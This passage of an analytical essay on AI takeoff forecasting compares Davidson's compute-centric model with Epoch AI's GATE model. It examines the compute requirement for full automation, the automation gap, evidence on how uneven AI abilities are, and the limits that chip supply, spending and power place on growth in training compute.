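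6. How much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer.

The gap stays fixed while the requirement changes, so neither the correlations nor the filter can explain why the requirement ranks first. Something in the simulation itself must make takeoff faster when the requirement is lower. According to Davidson, when the requirement is low, takeoff starts while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap just by increasing that share. Growth is therefore faster during an early takeoff than during a late one, as in the last section's example of slowing growth.

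The ranking itself is less reliable because it depends on how wide a range Davidson allowed for each input, and the requirement is uncertain by far more orders of magnitude than most of the others. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also warns that an input may matter a lot when all the others are set to their best guesses, but much less when they aren't. The reviewer asked for each input's average effect over many values of the others, and for the effects of changing inputs in pairs.

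### The same parameter in GATE

Epoch AI later built its own model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). The model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), also starts from effective compute and a full-automation requirement. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, more effective compute automates more tasks, and the extra output funds further spending.

Unlike Davidson's model, GATE has no wake-up in AI investment. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary investment, chips and research to maximize long-run consumption, with later consumption counting for less. By default, the planner can foresee how AI will develop, so it starts spending heavily at once. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the simulation was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world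 output. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they call far too aggressive to be plausible. Whether the target is easy or hard, much of the rise in spending comes before takeoff, so GATE probably has less of the late spending surge that shortens takeoff in Davidson's model.

AI also helps research less directly in GATE than in the Full Takeoff Model, where AI does research tasks alongside people. Epoch AI explains in GATE's documentation that chips and algorithms improve in response to research spending, so automation helps mainly by making the world richer. With the default settings, doubling that spending raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by only about 10%. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the technical paper, Greenblatt considers GATE better than earlier models at showing how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories.

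The default requirement in GATE is about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, and users can choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. These numbers come from Cotra, who counted in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but GATE sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 in 2025, so the same number is a harder target in GATE than in Davidson's model. However, GATE by default lets extra compute at inference make up for a training run that falls short by up to 2.5 orders of magnitude.

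Davidson's gap is an input of its own. In GATE, the user sets it as a fraction of the distance between the largest existing training run and the requirement:

gap in orders of magnitude = 0.55 × log₁₀(requirement / largest run at the start)

The largest run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives the following gaps.

| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Distance from the largest run | Automation gap |
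|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 7.3 orders of magnitude | 4.0 orders of magnitude |
| 3 × 10³⁶ (default) | 10.8 orders of magnitude | 5.9 orders of magnitude |
| 10⁴¹ | 15.3 orders of magnitude | 8.4 orders of magnitude |

Lowering the requirement by one order of magnitude thus narrows the gap in the simulation's inputs by 0.55 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew steadily, each year by which full automation came sooner would shorten takeoff by a little over half a year. But in Davidson's two sets of runs, the median takeoff shortens by only about an eighth of a year for each year by which the median arrival comes sooner.

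The paper describes the evidence for 0.55 as weak. Epoch AI reasoned that studies pointed to substantial automation within about a decade, and that a decade of growth at the current rate would bring the largest run to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The default requirement is six orders of magnitude higher, a gap of roughly 0.55 of the whole distance. This argument covers only one requirement and doesn't show that the fraction would be the same for a requirement a thousand times lower. If a user lowers the requirement but keeps the fraction fixed, the gap also shrinks, and the paper identifies the gap as the main control on how gradual automation is.

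In GATE, growth in hardware and algorithmic efficiency also slows towards zero as each approaches a fixed maximum. The growth rate has halved by the time efficiency is halfway to that maximum, measured in orders of magnitude. By default, the maximum for algorithms is 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency. If the requirement is very high, developers may therefore be crossing the gap after most of the easy efficiency gains have been made, which would lengthen takeoff further.

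Epoch AI's post announcing its model, *GATE* (2025), reports that even on conservative assumptions the world can build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. However, Epoch AI doesn't present the results as its own forecasts, and recommends GATE more for studying the general pattern of automation than for exact figures. GATE adds little independent support to Davidson's model on the connection between early arrival and fast takeoff, because both models take their compute requirement from Cotra and much of the connection in GATE comes from the formula for the gap.

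## Whether an easier target also means a smaller gap

GATE's formula narrows the automation gap whenever a user lowers the requirement, and Davidson's inputs tend to pair a low requirement with a narrow gap. Neither model tests whether a lower requirement implies a narrower gap. If AI that can do every cognitive task needed a thousand times less computation than expected, AI that can do a fifth of them might also need a thousand times less, and the gap would stay the same.

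### Where the ceiling matters

The strongest reason to expect a smaller gap is the limit described earlier. As long as AI can't yet do 20% of cognitive tasks, the gap must be smaller than the distance between the compute used in the largest training run and the compute required for full automation. How much this limit rules out depends on how much compute AI needs to do 20% of tasks.

The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates a minimum for that mark in two ways. Davidson first judged, from papers on scaling and from trying out GPT-2 and GPT-3, that 10²⁷ effective FLOP would be too little. He then extrapolated AI's economic value, which seemed to double about every two years, with the largest training run growing about tenfold in the same time. Doing 1% of cognitive work would be worth about $500 billion a year, and he doubted that the AI of 2022 could do that much. Even if it could, reaching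 20% would take a little over four more doublings, which puts the mark above 3 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP.

Suppose the 20% mark is at 10²⁸. If full automation requires 10³⁶, the gap can be up to eight orders of magnitude, which is the top of the range he finds plausible, so the ceiling rules out almost nothing. If full automation requires 10³⁰, the gap can be at most two orders of magnitude. But he would also lower the 20% mark if he learned that the requirement was 10³⁰, so the ceiling depends partly on judgement even where it limits the gap most.

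The upper limit on the gap has fallen since Davidson wrote. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP, which algorithmic gains since 2020 raise to more than 5 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP. A requirement of 10³⁰ is therefore at most 1.3 orders of magnitude away. For that requirement, Davidson guessed a gap of two to three orders of magnitude, which is now plausible only if AI has already passed the 20% mark. His overall guess of four orders of magnitude is still well within the limit if the requirement is 10³⁶.

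### Evidence about the size of the gap

Below the ceiling, the evidence is indirect. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each line of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for full automation | Sets the ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of current AI | Lower the ceiling | 3 |
| Differences between domains | About 5; at least 3, possibly 8 | 4 |
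| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | About 5; at least 4 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3; possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Brain size across species | About 3; possibly 1 | 2 |
| Training on long tasks | More than 5 | 2, or more if the requirement is high |

Davidson estimated the differences between domains from Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how GPT models' scores on language benchmarks rise with training compute. The first benchmark passes 90% about four orders of magnitude of compute before the last if scores rise in a straight line, and about five if they follow an S-curve. Davidson cut this gap to three, partly because one benchmark closely resembled what the models do in training and partly because newer training methods get more from each FLOP. He then added two orders of magnitude to allow for tasks nobody had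 tested, which brought his best guess to five. He did this because people choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current AI, while work in the economy varies far more.

Different kinds of training can also require very different amounts of compute. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, and GPT-1, an early language model, have similar numbers of parameters (139 million and 117 million). But AlphaStar took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 10¹⁹, a difference of four orders of magnitude. If some jobs require training by trial and error in an environment, as AlphaStar did, and others require only training on text, the gap could be at least that wide.

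Evidence from single domains is mixed. GPT-3 took about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more such jumps, or five orders of magnitude, would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, then lowered the estimate to four because of better training methods. In Go, about 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's Go program, so covering that range takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. Going from just below professional level to the world's best takes 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

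Comparisons between brains suggest smaller gaps. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", so he treats the human brain as a model roughly ten times larger. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as much compute. If chimpanzees fall just short of doing 20% of cognitive tasks, that suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude. The gap would be about one order of magnitude if training compute instead grows in line with what a brain uses over a lifetime of learning, since humans don't learn for ten times as long as chimpanzees. Starting from a rat brain gives a gap of four to six orders of magnitude, but Davidson finds it less plausible that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks.

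Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points in humans. A tenfold increase in brain size takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add roughly 110 points. He guesses that going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would cross the gap, which again gives two orders of magnitude of compute under the Chinchilla rule and one if compute follows lifetime learning. A range of 70 to 125 would halve these figures. Davidson calls this method "extrapolating heroically". It also treats ability as a single scale, but calculators are far better than people at multiplying seven-digit numbers and worse at everything else.

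But the need to train on long tasks could widen the gap. If AI can learn a fifth of the work from tasks that give feedback within ten seconds, but the hardest work needs training on tasks that last a month, that difference alone adds about five orders of magnitude to the gap. Davidson gives this little weight because he isn't sure that horizon length (how long a task takes to give feedback) is a useful concept, or that the two kinds of AI would differ so much on it.

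Davidson's other argument for a small gap is about how jobs combine tasks. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks and every job needs 90 of them, but firms can't hand over part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, firms can automate hardly anything until it has mastered nearly 90 of the 100, and soon afterwards they can automate whole jobs. Firms usually reorganise work to make partial automation possible, but according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, this typically takes decades. Davidson only counts a task as automatable if a firm could adapt to the AI within a year, so AI may have to be nearly good enough for full automation before it can do 20% of tasks.

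### Why averaging may understate it

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that Davidson gave too much weight to evidence such as progress at Go. The gap is the difference between tasks that are easy for AI and tasks that are hard for it. Progress at Go is weak evidence of its size, since AI passed the best human players while it was still useless at many ordinary jobs. The reviewer considers differences between domains far more relevant and notes that they may add up. If the hardest language task needs four orders of magnitude more compute than the easiest, and trial-and-error training adds another four, the total gap is eight orders of magnitude.

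The reviewer also objects to averaging. The brain comparisons leave out how AI's strengths differ from people's, so they give minimums. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it's at least five, the gap is at least five, rather than the average of three and a half. This is right about the minimums, and would push the best guess above four. But the difficulty of partial automation is a reason to expect a smaller gap, and taking the largest minimum doesn't account for it. The reviewer would rather model the delays directly, because a firm that takes years to reorganise may not behave like one waiting for slightly better AI.

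### What makes the requirement high

Davidson's guess for the gap rises with the requirement, from two or three orders of magnitude at 10³⁰ to five or six at 10³⁸, even though Go ratings and IQ scores stay the same. His guess rises because he gives the most weight to the ceiling when the requirement is low and to the argument from long training when it is high.

Cotra's formula, in which training compute is proportional to both the horizon length and the model's FLOP per second, shows when an easier target also means a smaller gap. If the hardest tasks need a horizon of one day instead of one month, the requirement for full automation falls 30-fold while the compute needed for the easier tasks doesn't change, so the gap also narrows 30-fold. But if matching a brain takes fewer FLOP per second than Cotra thought, for both easy and hard tasks, both thresholds fall by about the same factor and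 the gap stays about the same.

An easier target means a smaller gap only to the extent that the reduction is specific to the hardest tasks. In Davidson's guesses, the gap narrows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude cut from the compute requirement, as if somewhat less than half of any change came from the hardest tasks alone. That's a reasonable compromise, but he has no data on what the share would be.

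### How uneven AI's abilities are now

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives a better idea of the spread between tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, where a model scores about 50% on a benchmark if its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has a difficulty of zero. GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, and the best models had been improving by about 0.55 a year. A benchmark on which GPT-5 scores about 50% is therefore almost five years of progress harder than WinoGrande. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year, so this gap is about five orders of magnitude of effective compute, close to Finnveden's figure.

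The hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models of late 2025, so the full spread was wider. However, Ho and colleagues think they overestimated those benchmarks' difficulty because so few models had scored well on them. They also found that a single ability number predicts scores fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results. This supports the idea that AI advances along a single scale of difficulty, though with exceptions. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse at a benchmark that uses images.

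However, benchmark tasks differ from the work people do in their jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Average success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The leading models were gaining 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so the gap between those two fields equals about two years of progress, or roughly two orders of magnitude of effective compute.

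That is better read as a minimum. Averages for whole fields hide differences between tasks, and Mertens and colleagues left out tasks where GPT-4 estimated that AI would save less than 10% of the time. They probably excluded the tasks that are hardest for AI, which determine the compute required for full automation.

Their results for longer tasks weaken one argument for a wide gap. Tasks that take people ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. If long tasks are only slightly harder than short ones, the hardest work may not need vastly more training. But a task's length isn't the same as the horizon needed to learn it, and earlier studies of software and research tasks found success rates falling much more steeply with task length.

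Better algorithms and larger models also seem to help in different ways. Newer models improved on older ones about equally at all task lengths, while larger models beat smaller ones of the same period mainly on short tasks and only modestly on long ones. If the hardest tasks are long, the gap may be wider for a developer who relies on larger models than for one with better algorithms. Effective compute doesn't capture this difference, because it counts a larger training run and a better algorithm as interchangeable.

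Unevenness can also make partial automation harder. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. Small changes in phrasing can turn a good answer into a bad one. A firm that can't tell in advance which answers will be wrong has to check them all, which may cancel the savings. AI could then be able to do far more than 20% of tasks before firms could readily hand over that many, so the gap as Davidson defines it would be narrower than the spread in ability.

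These studies all measure the spread between tasks for existing AI. They can't show how wide that spread would be if full automation required less compute, so they are better evidence about the size of the gap than about whether it depends on the compute requirement.

### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

With the requirement held fixed, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation forward, because weaker AI starts helping with research sooner.

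Suppose the requirement is 10³⁶ effective FLOP, the largest run starts at 10²⁷, and people alone would increase the size of that run tenfold each year. Suppose also that AI speeds up this growth only after the 20% mark, by the smallest multiplier in Davidson's model, so that crossing the gap takes 40% as long as it otherwise would.

| Gap | 20% of tasks | Takeoff | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
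| 4 orders of magnitude | Year 5 | 1.6 years | Year 6.6 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | Year 3 | 2.4 years | Year 5.4 |

Widening the gap adds 0.8 years to takeoff and brings full automation forward by 1.2 years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* reports the same two-to-three ratio from the full simulation.

If the gap narrows too, an easier target brings full automation forward by less. When the requirement falls by one order of magnitude and the gap stays the same, full automation arrives a year sooner. If the gap also narrows by 0.4 orders of magnitude, full automation arrives about nine months sooner and takeoff shortens by about two months. Even if the gap narrowed by a whole order of magnitude, full automation would arrive almost five months sooner. In this example, a lower requirement always means an earlier arrival, and it also means a shorter takeoff whenever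 the gap narrows.

A forecaster who is unsure of the requirement should therefore expect early arrival and fast takeoff to go together, while one who is sure of the requirement but unsure of the gap should expect early arrival to go with a slow takeoff. Davidson concludes that full automation can probably be avoided before 2060 only if the requirement is high and the gap is narrow, in which case takeoff would be late and fast.

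### One curve for every task

This trade-off relies on knowing when weaker AI starts to help, and the Full Takeoff Model doesn't treat that as a separate question. A critic who examined its code found that two numbers, the requirement and the gap, determine the compute needed for every level of automation. The code takes the seventh root of the gap, calls it "unit", and divides the requirement by a power of that unit. The power depends on the share of tasks:

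| Share of tasks AI can do | Power of the unit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 10% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 |
| 0% | 10.5 |

The model interpolates between these points. Since unit⁷ is the whole gap, it gives the correct 20% mark. The 5% mark is 2.5 units lower, so it equals the 20% mark divided by the gap raised to the power 0.36. If a user makes the hardest tasks harder but keeps the 20% mark fixed, the gap widens and the easiest tasks become easier.

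This need not be the case. A forecaster might still think that text training is enough for a fifth of the work, but decide that the rest needs compute-intensive trial-and-error training. That should not change their forecast of how soon AI can do the first 5%. The critic therefore wrote an alternative curve that matches Davidson's best guess but sets the lower levels as fixed fractions of the 20% level: 0.139 for 10% of tasks, 0.037 for 5% and 0.01 for 0%. The 50% level becomes a weighted average of the 20% and 100% levels, with a weight of about 0.005 on the 100% level.

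The table shows what each curve gives when the requirement rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the 20% mark stays at 10³². The entries are exponents of ten, so 30.6 means 10^30.6 effective FLOP.

| Share of tasks | Requirement 10³⁶, both curves | Requirement 10³⁹, Davidson's curve | Requirement 10³⁹, critic's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
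| 50% | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 |
| 100% | 36 | 39 | 39 |

With Davidson's curve, AI can do 5% of tasks with less than a tenth of the compute. Wake-up, the surge in investment once AI can do 6% of tasks, comes about 2.5 years earlier, so AI also reaches 20% earlier. With the critic's curve, the early milestones don't move, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6. Some of that difference probably comes from the middle of the critic's curve, where doing half of all tasks takes 50 times as much compute as on Davidson's. That part of the curve is also an assumption, and the critic doesn't claim it's right.

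The oddity can even make wake-up come sooner when automation gets harder. The critic got this result by starting with the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and raising the requirement from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³³ and the gap from two orders of magnitude to five. These changes make both 20% and 100% of tasks harder to automate.

The critic's second example, a much easier target, supposes that 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and that a clever technique then makes the same AI capable of everything. The requirement for full automation falls from 10³⁶ to 10³², and the gap almost disappears. In Davidson's code, even the easiest tasks then need about 10³², so AI does nothing useful until it can do everything. Wake-up comes three years later, and full automation arrives only a little over a year sooner. With the critic's curve, the wake-up date doesn't change and full automation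 arrives 3.4 years sooner. Takeoff lasts less than a year in both cases.

So takeoff is still fast after the correction, but the change in arrival date roughly triples. The code probably also makes arrival dates look less sensitive to the requirement in some of Davidson's comparisons. When he raises the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and widens the gap from four orders of magnitude to six, the 20% mark rises tenfold but the 5% mark only doubles. Changing the requirement alone doesn't cause this problem, because every level then moves by the same factor.

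Davidson commented on the critique before it appeared, and it includes some of his views. He suggested that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, then, other things equal, we should expect them to be more bunched below 20% too. This reasonably supports some connection between the two ranges, but not the exact one in the code. He seems to have chosen the curve partly for convenience, and it doesn't match his expectations. He thought the gap between about 1% and 20% of tasks was at least roughly as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, but the code makes the gap between 0% and 20% only half as large. When the critic adjusted the new curve to fit Davidson's stated view, full automation came a little over two years sooner.

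### When the causes aren't independent

A more basic objection to the claim that, at a fixed requirement, slower takeoff means earlier arrival is that whatever makes takeoff slow may also delay arrival in other ways. The claim holds if a user widens the gap and changes nothing else. But if AI is hard to fit into existing work, the later tasks take longer to automate, and researchers may also find it harder to make up for a shortage of human work with more AI work. Costly integration might also leave little demand for AI that is expensive to run.

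The critic represented this by widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven and not letting extra thinking time make up for a smaller training run. The critic also lowered ρ, the parameter for how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others, from −0.5 to −1.25. With the requirement unchanged, takeoff became slower and full automation also came later. The example doesn't show that this combination is likely, only that the trade-off can't be inferred from the model without an argument that the causes are separate.

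The critic made a similar objection to Davidson's claim that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard. If the first tasks are easy to automate but the later ones need high-quality data that nobody has, investors could lose interest and progress could slow for years, even though the compute requirement was never very high. The ceiling still limits the gap in orders of magnitude, but developers may take a long time to cross even a small gap. Davidson replied that many people haven't thought through such scenarios in detail and may not have given them any probability. The critic saw this as another reason for caution, since such people could adopt the model's assumptions without noticing them.

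For the same reason, the critic thinks it is premature to list how missing factors might bias the model's results before there are grounds for believing that the model combines its inputs roughly as the world does. That standard is hard to meet for any forecast of something unprecedented, but it is a good reason to rely more on the ceiling than on the simulated trade-off, because the ceiling needs only arithmetic and a judgement about what AI can do now.

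New kinds of work are a further difficulty, because Davidson's percentages refer to the tasks of 2020. If automation creates important tasks that AI can't do, being able to do all the old ones won't amount to full automation. Davidson suggests lowering ρ and including the new tasks in the requirement. The critic replies that the requirement would then depend on when full automation happens, so a user would have to forecast the future economy before running the model. The critic thinks it would be better to say that the model doesn't apply. If the requirement does depend on the date, that is another reason for early arrival to go with fast takeoff. An early arrival leaves little time for new work to appear, while a late one could leave decades in which new work keeps raising the requirement.

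## How limits on spending and chips slow the growth of effective compute

How strongly slowing growth in effective compute links early arrival to fast takeoff depends on when the slowdown comes and how sharp it is.

### Where the growth comes from

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The *Takeoff speeds report* splits spending on the largest training run into the world's spending on chips and the share of those chips that the run uses. Adding cheaper computation gives three factors:

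growth in training compute = growth in world spending on chips × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in the run's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's trends show the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold, which implies that spending grows about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports the same 1.7-fold growth in the capital spending of the big cloud companies. Training compute grows 5-fold a year, twice the factor for chip sales, so the largest run's share doubles every year.

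| Source of growth | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 1.7-fold | 0.23 |
| More FLOP per dollar | 1.5-fold | 0.17 |
| Larger share of the world's chips in one run | 2-fold | 0.30 |
| All three | 5-fold | 0.70 |

The last factor is a little smaller if one compares training runs with the total computing power of all chips in use, which tripled in 2025, rather than with new sales. The fivefold trend has also become harder to check, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025. Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke this pattern. Continuing it would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

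A run's share of the world's computing power depends on how many chips it uses and how long it lasts. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for roughly half of the growth in that share. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, though it could be any time from 2025 to 2029.

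### A share that can rise quickly, but only once

The fastest way to enlarge a training run is to increase the share of the world's chips it uses, because those chips already exist. The developer has to acquire them and make them work together, but doesn't have to wait for new factories. Once a run uses as large a share as is practical, later runs can grow only as fast as the world's supply of computing power.

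Davidson put the practical maximum for a training run at about 10% of the computation that the world's chips can do in a year, for example 30% of the chips for four months. Drew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated for him that the yearly total was 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP counting only separate graphics chips, and 2 × 10²⁹ including the slower processors in devices such as phones. The largest public training run as of July 2022 had used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the practical maximum was 1,000 to 10,000 times larger.

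He expected most of this room to disappear before takeoff. He thought spending on the largest training run would rise about 400-fold by 2030, from $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's spending on suitable chips would rise only about fivefold. That would use up roughly two orders of magnitude and leave one or two.

Davidson's estimate of how fast a developer could use the rest was a "wild guess". The share had grown tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. He assumed slower growth, tenfold every two years, once investors recognise AI's value, because linking more chips is difficult. But he could imagine a hundredfold increase in one year. In that scenario, one buyer makes a deal for most of a year's output from TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips, or Nvidia, which designs them, and then trains a model 100 times larger than any before it. If the automation gap is two orders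 of magnitude or less, the purchase could be enough to cross it.

Developers could rule this out by making their training runs as large as possible before takeoff, which would leave no room to enlarge them once it started. Davidson doesn't recommend doing so, partly because larger runs now could trigger the surge in investment years earlier.

### How much room is left

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. One Nvidia H100 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, they could do about 10³⁰ operations in a year. Davidson's 10% would then be 10²⁹ operations, or 200 times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

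Newer models have probably used more. A LessWrong discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The first figure leaves room for a run about 100 times larger, and the second for one about 80 times larger.

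In 2022, the largest training run used three orders of magnitude less compute than the total supply of discrete graphics chips could provide. Developers have since used up about one of those three. The largest run grew several hundredfold, but the chip supply also grew about 50-fold, far more than Davidson had allowed for. This comparison is rough because Lohn's figure included gaming chips, while Epoch AI's covers only AI chips.

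A developer can't easily use all of the remaining room. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It needed them for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training. If it had used them all for a single four-month training run, at 40% of maximum speed, it could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Mythos. A developer can therefore gain about one order of magnitude from its own chips, but only by taking them away from experiments and customers. To gain a second, it would need other companies' chips. Most of these would have to come from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI finds own 71% of the world's AI computing power.

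Buying most of a year's AI chips has also become much more expensive. Davidson valued the whole AI chip market at about $20 billion in 2022. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres is now close to $1 trillion a year, so the same purchase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI added about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's new supply. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, half of that year's chips could perform about 10²⁹ FLOP in four months, enough for a training run about 100 times larger than today's. But the buyer would probably have to be a government or a group of the largest companies.

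### Money, chips and electricity

Once the share stops rising, fivefold annual growth has to come from spending and cheaper chips alone. Chips improve 1.49-fold a year, so spending would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would pass $11 trillion, a tenth of world output, after two years. In Davidson's model, spending on computation stops growing at about that level, because firms would be paying for AI much as they now pay for human work.

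Spending is already straining the companies that do most of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To spend more than that cash flow, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. At the current growth rate of 1.7-fold a year, spending would reach $10 trillion in a little over four years. Chip sales can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for much longer than that unless the world economy starts growing much faster.

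Turning money into working chips also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates how long a developer must wait at each level of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
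| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Few investors will commit to a thousandfold increase in investment at once, so they fund one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait between steps, so growth slows as investment rises. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was worth about $15 billion in 2025. On the previous trend it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but the growing delays move that date to about 2035.

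Companies have so far built faster than this. The forecast started from growth of 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's computing hardware, but by November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth across all AI chips has slowed since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation.

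Electricity hasn't stopped the growth either. The data centres OpenAI uses drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. Builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean a doubling time of at least 11 months. That is some evidence of a slowdown, though another company could build something larger before then.

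US export controls on advanced chips matter here only if they change how fast the world's largest training runs grow. They seem to affect where chips go more than how many are made. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own chips and has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. As long as Chinese developers are that far behind, the growth of the largest runs depends mostly on what American companies can buy.

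### When growth has to slow

The limits would take effect at different times. Training runs stop getting longer around 2027, which by itself would cut the growth of compute from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts that the largest models of 2028 will use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 15 times its estimate for 2026, or a little less than fourfold growth a year.

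The next limit is how much larger a share of the world's AI computing power the leading companies can take. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can't grow faster than the world's. OpenAI's plans, which Whitfill and colleagues used for their forecast, also show growth slowing from about 2028.

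Chip supply might sustain the trend slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that there would be enough chips in 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Training compute that grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025 would reach the central estimate in early 2030. So growth probably slows somewhat between 2027 and 2030, as the share runs out, and more sharply in the early 2030s if spending reaches its ceiling.

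### Crossing the gap before and after the slowdown

The table shows how long it would take to cross a gap of two or four orders of magnitude at each stage, ignoring any help from AI. The figures are based on algorithmic efficiency now tripling every year, which adds 0.48 orders of magnitude a year to the growth of training compute. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute.

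| Stage | Growth of training compute | Gap of 2 / gap of 4, algorithms keep their pace | Gap of 2 / gap of 4, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth | 5-fold a year | 1.7 / 3.4 years | 1.7 / 3.4 years |
| The share has stopped rising | 2.5-fold a year | 2.3 / 4.5 years | 3.0 / 6.0 years |
| Spending has stopped rising too | 1.5-fold a year | 3.1 / 6.2 years | 6.9 / 13.8 years |

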